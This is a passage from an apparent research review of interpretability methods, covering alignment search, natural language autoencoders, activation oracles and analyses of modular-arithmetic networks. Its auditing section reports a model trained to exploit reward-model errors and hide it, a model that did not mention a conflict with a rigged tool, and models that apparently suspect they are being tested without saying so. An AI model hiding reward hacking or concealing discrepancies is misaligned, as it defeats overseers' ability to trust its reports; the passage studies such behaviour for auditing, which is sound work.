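Finding the gender rule does no harm because nobody would believe it, but a carry in addition is more dangerous because an analyst would expect to find one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Standard distributed alignment search, which only rotates the axes, had failed to find a carry in the model. When the researchers also let the search stretch and skew two of the dimensions, it found a carry that worked.

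Three further results suggest that this carry is false:

- Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.
- When the researchers moved activations around within the two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. A different direction, at right angles to it, raised or lowered the answer by 10. For a real variable, the number of a verb's subject, the two directions could be aligned.
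- The same information about the carry could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one never does.

The first result is not conclusive, because other parts of the model might make up for what was removed. But the three results together are good evidence that the model does not use these dimensions to carry.

Both false variables were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised analysts to look. Their splitting test may also miss this error, because a direction that separates the inputs can be a real feature that the network uses for something else. An analyst who searched only for the carry would have found a high score for the textbook algorithm and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

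### Testing a match

The simplest precaution is to fix the type of map before looking at the scores, but there is no agreed way to choose it. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend linear maps when the analyst has reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise a compromise between a map's complexity and its accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that some neuroscientists consider even unrestricted linear maps too permissive. An analyst can at least report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, for example, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

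Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but only if the inputs don't repeat what the map memorised. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names in them had appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained model, so its earlier success there had depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well. Testing on new inputs does not expose every error, however. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer kept its effect on new names and new wording.

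Their random-weight test exposed that error, so any search needs a null baseline, such as an untrained network or a randomised component. This baseline can still miss a parasite feature, because training may have created both directions that the map links.

To find out whether a score favours one algorithm over another, an analyst also has to search for the rival. Sutter and colleagues did this with two ways of computing the same answer, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)". They trained some networks to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in particular neurons, and others to do the same for the second. Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases:

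| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map: right algorithm | Linear map: rival | Flexible map: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

With a flexible map, a near-perfect score is about equally likely whichever algorithm the network uses, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the analyst would "confirm" whichever algorithm they tried first. With a linear map, the score is informative only when compared with the rival's score. Without that comparison, 75% might look like partial support, because a swap that did nothing would have scored about 50%. The test also favoured linear maps, because the researchers had made these networks store the variables in a form that linear maps can find.

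The comparison is fair only if the analyst searches equally hard for each algorithm's variable. Searching 12 layers for a favourite variable and only one for its rival gives the favourite many more chances to succeed by accident. Both searches therefore need to cover the same layers and use the same kinds of map, amount of training and number of restarts.

One of the rivals should be an algorithm that nobody believes, such as the rule linking gender to the verb. If the search finds that variable as easily as the expected one, the score is not evidence for the expected one. Even if the expected variable scores clearly higher, the analyst still needs separate evidence of where the network represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention need not show where the network represents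 each variable. Separate evidence could be, for example, that removing the activations in question damages the behaviour, or that the components expected to write the variable are the ones that do.

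## Explanations written by language models

An analyst who searches for a variable chooses the algorithm, but newer tools also write the explanation. In an early step, a language model labeled neurons using passages that activated them. Some tools now translate an activation directly into a paragraph of English, and others plan and run their own experiments. Part of the choice between rival hypotheses then happens inside the tool, and the analyst may not see which alternatives it passed over.

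### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the language model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
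- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor did well with it. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

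FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a first training stage. They cut passages off at random points, showed Claude Opus 4.5 the truncated text but not the activation, and asked which four or five features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks Claude to imagine what a model is thinking.

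This stage determines the style of the explanations. The summaries' style persisted through later training, and a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from it. An NLA will therefore usually produce a fluent account of what a model could plausibly be thinking, whether or not the account is right, so its fluency is not evidence of its accuracy.

Editing a description gives better evidence that the descriptions contain real information. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description's rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for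 it about half the time.

### False claims and two rules for reading

The same descriptions of the couplet also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Researchers call such errors confabulation, meaning fluent but false statements that are often on the right theme. In one example, the NLA described a text about Korean historical records and named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model split descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* Claims about the text's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a named person or thing and 24% for claims about a specific detail. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

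The researchers therefore trust the themes in NLA output more than the details, and they give a specific claim more weight if it appears repeatedly.

Both rules have limits. The researchers could test them only on claims about the input text, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about what the model is thinking. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because activations at neighbouring words have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all, so a mistake it tends to make could recur too. Reading for themes leaves the analyst a lot of freedom. A transcript of a few hundred words produces more than a thousand short passages, and an analyst with a hypothesis in mind will probably find some that fit it.

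### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Researchers can limit that freedom by deciding what to count and comparing it with a baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. An obvious explanation is that the word "vodka" triggered the switch.

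The NLA's descriptions suggested that the word "vodka" had not caused the model to answer in Russian, because they referred to Russian before the word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted the NLA's references to languages across five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not mentioning foreign languages at random.

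The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model trained on these would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Here the NLA supplied a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from elsewhere. Such a specific kind of faulty data would have been unlikely to turn up if the hypothesis were wrong. But proving that the data caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without it.

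### "Noticed" or "planned to deceive"

In another case from the audit, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that stored answer. They also mentioned deception, which fit at least two accounts. The model might have planned to mislead the user about the tool's result, or it might only have registered that its answer differed from the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the second account because the mentions of deception appeared only at the word where the model gave its answer.

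They checked part of this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. This supports the claim that the model used a stored answer. It does not distinguish noticing from planning, because a model could rely on a stored answer in either case.

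That choice depends on the NLA's descriptions showing no sign of a plan before the answer, and the NLA can miss things. In a different test, where a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions of neighbouring words showed no sign of the suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the descriptions would reveal a plan to deceive 40% of the time if there were one, and would wrongly suggest one 5% of the time if there were not. Finding no sign of a plan would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which would lower an analyst's confidence that there is a plan from 50% to only 39%.

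The researchers may well be right, and nothing indicates that they preferred the milder account because it was milder. But an analyst with that bias could have reached the same conclusion from the same descriptions.

A similar question is whether models suspect a test without saying so. NLA descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model voiced it that often on only one. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way, so the results do not establish that the model believes it is being tested. They add that analysts can most easily confirm an NLA's hypotheses about ordinary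 behaviour, but often lack an independent check for hidden beliefs and deception, which auditors most want to detect.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested whether low loss means that a description is true, in which case the loss could serve as the check. They did this by changing what the NLA learned in its first stage. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. In one summary, a Latin American textile art originated in medieval Portuguese fishing villages.

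They then had a newer Claude model judge the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each NLA. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, whereas the word usually means convincing.

| Summaries used in the first stage | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | True claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

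After training, the two NLAs reconstructed almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's explanations less truthful while improving its reconstructions. An analyst could not have told from the final FVEs alone which NLA had been trained on false summaries.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. A few true words may be enough for the reconstructor, since Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it made up the rest. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

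Reinforcement learning can undo some of what the model learns in the first stage, however. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes a bias that doesn't help reconstruction, but it may keep a false statement that does.

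These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) covered more models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

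The descriptions were still informative. A language model that read only a description could pick the true continuation of the source text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A reader can thus learn a good deal from a description in which most claims are wrong, which makes it easy to trust any one claim too much.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude models. The studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear which pattern is typical. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it, which might penalise a correct statement about what the model was about to write.

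They propose a different reward, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. A description can then be rewarded for ruling out some possible activations even if it does not change the best single guess. In the Gemma model they tested, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions were about as useful as before.

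### Recognising an activation without describing it

Reconstruction can succeed with false descriptions because the loss measures only whether the right activation can be recovered from a description, not whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation. The claim about softening bad news is the actual explanation, and if it adds nothing to the reconstruction, an analyst could delete it or replace it with a false one without lowering the score.

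Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by giving several descriptions to the reconstructor and ranking them by how close each reconstruction came to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the NLA's own description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The NLA's own description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

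Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept the versions that a judge model confirmed had changed in meaning. The original won against these versions only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The angles between activations show why. The reconstructor normally misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. For activations of length 1, the loss at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, which gives the last column here:

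| Change to the description | Average increase in the angle | Approximate increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° | 0.5% |
| Light rewording, same meaning | 1.78° | 17% |
| Description of another activation | 23.86° | 320% |

Training that tries to reduce this loss has far more reason to preserve a choice of words than to get one claim right.

Denamganaï predicted that fluent false versions would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, but reports that they were easier. The original beat the mechanical swaps only about half the time, so there may be a weak preference for truth. When an outside model reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical damage was only 2.1% of what substituting another activation's description would cause, which is evidence against the possibility that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private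 code.

The 60.2% has a more serious weakness. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, whereas Lek and colleagues found that the source text failed to support 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this language model. If the original claim was already false, the comparison is between two false claims, and nobody could do better than guess. Suppose only 7% of the altered claims had been true. A perfect judge of truth would win those comparisons and half of the rest:

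0.07 + 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 54%

The true share may have been higher in Denamganaï's conversations, but without knowing it we cannot say how much of the poor result comes from the NLA's failure to distinguish true from false. This problem does not affect the perfect score against other activations or the argument about the loss, which follows from the loss's definition.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

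A true description can also mislead if the verbaliser supplied the content itself. For the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a description that mentions Texas might mean that the model had computed "Texas" by that point. Or the activation might contain only "Dallas", and the verbaliser, which is also a language model, might have added the state from its own training. Only the first case supports the hypothesis that the model reasons in two steps.

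Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied this problem in two earlier methods. One inserts an activation into a language model without further training, and the other trains a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers compared both with a control in which the same language model answered from the input text alone. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, the control and the trained method were each right 64% of the time for one model, and the untrained method was right 38% of the time. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show whether a method reads the model's internal knowledge.

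Li and colleagues then separated the two sources of knowledge. They taught a model invented facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and asked verbalisers that had not learned these facts to report them from the model's activations. Both methods scored 0%. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the facts, so a faithful report should not have contained them. The trained method still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbaliser could guess among them only because it had learned them itself.

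This study did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two usually contain the same knowledge, and readers can rarely tell from a correct description whether its content came from the model or the verbaliser.

### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer an analyst's questions about another model's activations. Oracles provide some of the best evidence that a verbaliser can report something it does not already know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses a test in which researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle has not had this training, so it must get the word from the activations. Four oracles named the right word in 17% to 65% of samples, so the 0% in Li and colleagues' experiment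 is not a general limit on such methods.

A question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could guess a sensible reply from the question. An NLA receives no question, so a reference to Russian in its output is stronger evidence. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

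Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's stated confidence is useless for catching such inventions. One oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about the same secret word, and its stated confidence was higher on average when it was wrong. Asking the question 20 times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better. For those two answers, this method gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

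The most accurate method was to list 20 candidate words and compare the probability the oracle gave to each. This more than doubled accuracy in some cases, but it needs a complete list. The method always returns one of the candidates, so an analyst who lists only hypotheses that seem sensible will get one of them back even when the truth is something else. Agreement across repeated answers does not guarantee a correct answer either, since an oracle that relies on its own assumptions may make the same mistake every time.

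### Research agents and published circuits

Other systems also plan the experiments. Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that explains the components of a circuit researchers had already found. In each round, the agent reviews the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses further experiments, such as patching or checking what a head attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, it replaced the verb of giving with one of talking to test whether a head responded only to verbs of giving. After the agent has examined every component, a language model groups those that seem to have the same function.

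Listing several hypotheses should in principle protect against settling on the first one. Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, including the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and one with 64 heads in a larger model. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions of the same circuit.

The agent's explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often, but so did those of a much simpler system, in which the same language model saw a fixed set of results and answered once. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, but the extra experiments brought no consistent improvement.

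Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. For some other tasks, it could guess the components' roles from superficial clues without reasoning from the experiments. An agent that remembers or guesses the published answer gets the same score as one that discovers it, so agreement with that answer is poor evidence that the agent can explain a circuit nobody has studied. The matching also makes success easier. The published account of one circuit has only two groups of components, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

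The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. The agent's experiments first cast doubt on the "previous-token" label, which fit its head only 42% of the time. In a task about which object is in which box, both systems described several heads differently from the original paper. The scoring counts such disagreements as errors, so an agent could score higher by repeating a plausible label than by following the evidence.

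Haklay and colleagues propose an additional measure that does not use human explanations, so it does not reward agreement with a published label. It tests whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another in the network. They acknowledge that the measure does not solve every problem they found. Two components might be interchangeable even if the description of what they both do is wrong.

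### Where an auditing agent looks for the fault

An agent's expectations can also affect which evidence it looks at. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a model with a known fault. Earlier researchers had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

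The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting these errors. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably benefit from them. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward model bias. The researchers had changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which favours such reports. They tuned the new scheme against their own grades for 22 reports and then kept it fixed for all the runs.

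Some agents could also search the training data. Those given only the earlier data, which contained the made-up documents, did better than those given all of it. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, while agents given all the data mostly searched the later part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think these agents strongly expected the fault to come from later training.

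That expectation was reasonable and partly correct, since later training did teach the behaviour, but it led the agent away from the documents that explained the behaviour. This looks like confirmation bias in choosing where to search, though the larger collection may also have distracted the agent by giving it more to read. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting those documents in the later data for some models. An agent that expects to find the fault there should then do well even with all the data. An agent that is merely distracted should still do worse than one given only the part that contains the documents.

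## Separating rival mechanisms in networks trained on modular addition and permutations

To separate two explanations, an analyst has to work out where their predictions differ before running an experiment. Small networks trained on modular addition or permutations illustrate this, because several groups studied nearly identical networks and published conflicting accounts of them.

### Adding on a circle

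Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers, wrapping round at 113. It first memorised the 30% of pairs in its training data, and only much later got the others right.

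They concluded that the network treats addition as rotation, a method now known as the clock algorithm. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then adds the two angles using the rule

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar rule for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. The network used five circles with different frequencies and added up their logits.

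The evidence for the clock formula looked strong. Activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed, and the MLP's activations contained cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, and removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

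*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) proposes a rival, described as "less intuitive, but comprehensible". In the pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies towards 12, and the midpoint of 5 and 7 lies towards 6. Both pairs add up to 12, so a midpoint in either of these opposite slices means the answer is 12. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but a different sum.

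### Deriving a prediction that separates them

The midpoint of a and b is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The last bracket is a point on the unit circle, so the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so with a frequency of 1 this distance is 1 when a = b and about 0.03 when a − b = 29.

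The network still has to double the angle to get from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). It can do this with absolute values, which ReLUs can compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two algorithms then give these logits:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, c = a + b, so the shared cosine is 1. The clock's logit for that answer is then the same for every pair, while the pizza's shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

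The shared cosine also explains why most of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues fits both algorithms. Under either one, activations vary regularly, the MLP's activations contain cos(w(a + b)), and removing an important frequency does damage. The fit to the logits is more informative. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain

(2/π)² ÷ ½ ≈ 81%

of the variation in its logits, where 2/π is the average of the extra factor and ½ is the average of its square. The 95% therefore favours the clock in that network, but an analyst needs the rival formula to know that 81% is the figure to beat. Even this comparison is not decisive, because a pizza network can learn extra circles that strengthen its weak pairs and bring its logits closer to the clock's.

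### What the networks did

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that used ordinary, learned attention to one whose attention stayed constant. Constant attention can only add the inputs, so it cannot do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires.

Both networks solved the task, so accuracy could not distinguish them. The constant-attention network had three main circles, with frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. By the formula above, these are weakest, respectively, for numbers that differ by 26 or 33, 10 or 49, and 2 or 57, so the other circles can compensate where one is weak. The researchers kept only one circle in the embedding to expose its weak spots.

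They also used two measures on the full networks. The first compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so making the same change to either has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is close to 0 if a − b largely determines the logit.

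| Test | Pizza predicts | Clock predicts | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | 100% | Lower | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | Low | High | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle | Zero at some values of a − b | Unaffected by a − b | Zero at some values of a − b | Unaffected by a − b |

For single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula 75%.

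Networks with learned attention can use the pizza algorithm instead of the clock. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a much wider network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a pizza. They also suspected that some networks combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves that the researchers left for later study. Evidence against one algorithm was therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

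### Whether the clock exists

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in the networks responds to a set of answers that lie close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves one answer.

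To support this, they replaced each first-layer neuron's input with the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, and accuracy stayed at 100% across many settings. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. But they accept that "very different" clock and pizza circuits could carry out the shared algorithm. Two explanations can describe the same general algorithm and still give conflicting accounts of what a particular layer computes.

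The researchers also describe how their hypothesis changed. They first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors, and early results supported this. They then found that networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that did not. Because the two kinds of neuron behaved alike, the researchers broadened the hypothesis to cover both. They did this in response to contrary evidence, but the broader hypothesis is also harder to refute because it allows more kinds of network.

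In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency in each. A clock that had already added the angles would put these inputs on the rim of a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do, and two directions explained more than 99% of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

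This is good evidence against the version of the clock in which attention adds the angles before the MLP, but weaker evidence against the original account, because Nanda and colleagues said the attention and MLP layers compute the sum together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock cannot occur, but the proof assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. A clock in the attention layer would break that assumption, so how well the proof applies to real networks depends on how closely their neurons satisfy it. They report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention also contain a term for the sum a + b.

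Their measurements still separate the two types of network. In their table, they report a "very strong difference" between learned and constant attention in how similar the inputs' effects are, although in the text they describe the two types as "very close to each other under all metrics". The gap in distance irrelevance was smaller.

They also suggest that such gaps can arise because the waves for a and b are out of step in some neurons. Networks without attention can have this property if they receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and these networks score like clocks on both measures. Zhong and colleagues had already found high distance irrelevance in such networks, so their test can give evidence against a pizza without showing that the network is a clock.

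Researchers could learn more by replacing the neurons' inputs in the released learned-attention network with simple waves, as McCracken and colleagues did in other networks, and measuring distance irrelevance as well as accuracy. If distance irrelevance stayed near 0.85, the network would not need attention to multiply anything. If it fell sharply, the small part of the inputs that the waves leave out would matter.

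An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from how researchers display a network's weights. Earlier researchers reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication therefore becomes addition when researchers order the numbers by exponent.

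### Matrices or cosets

In the second task, a network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and has to output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. Researchers still use this task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, trains networks on 40% of the pairs and tests them on the other 8,640.

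Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Each comparison gives a number, the trace, which is highest for the right answer. The clock is a special case, because matrices can also represent rotations.

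They found that the traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and the same two sets accounted for nearly all of the variation in the embeddings. They could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the MLP's activations by changing coordinates. Removing the main product from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and concluded instead that the network detects simpler properties, such as whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutations that do this form a coset, one of several equal-sized sets into which the 120 permutations divide.

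A neuron can help test whether two permutations, applied in turn, move the object in place 5 to place 1. It adds two scores. The first depends on where the first permutation moves the object, and runs from −4 for place 1 to 4 for place 5. The second depends on the place from which the second permutation fills place 1, and runs from 4 for place 1 to −4 for place 5. The scores cancel exactly when these places match, which is when the object ends up in place 1. A ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish them from a match. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, and their results together identify any permutation.

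The matrix and coset accounts share so much evidence because a permutation matrix records which cosets a permutation belongs to. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if the permutation moves object j to place i, and 0 otherwise. The trace then counts how many objects the true result and a proposed answer send to the same place, which is also the number of cosets they share. The main matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found are 4 × 4, but they carry equivalent information, and their trace is always lower by 1. Outputs that follow the trace therefore cannot show which account is right, and neither can a change of coordinates that recovers the matrices.

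Some of the interventions that Stander and colleagues ran separate the accounts better than others. When they reversed the signs of both inputs, accuracy stayed at 100%, and when they reversed only one, it fell to zero. The coset account predicts this because the two scores still cancel when both are reversed. But matrix multiplication predicts it too, since (−A)(−B) = AB, whereas (−A)B = −AB, which would give the right answer the lowest logit.

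Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values was a better test. In the coset account, any total other than zero means "no", so a neuron that responds to both positive and negative totals should work better. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell.

| Result | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the trace | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Reversing both signs does no harm | Predicts it | Predicts it |
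| Absolute values lower the loss | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Neurons' inputs are nearly constant within a coset | Does not predict it | Predicts it |

Across 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, more than 99% of neurons showed at least some of the pattern in the last row, and most showed it almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 five-object networks, removing the neurons that lacked the pattern did not change accuracy. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial 1 × 1 matrices that record whether a permutation is even or odd. These results count against the matrix account as originally stated, but they do not show that the coset account is complete.

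### Using a proof to test an explanation

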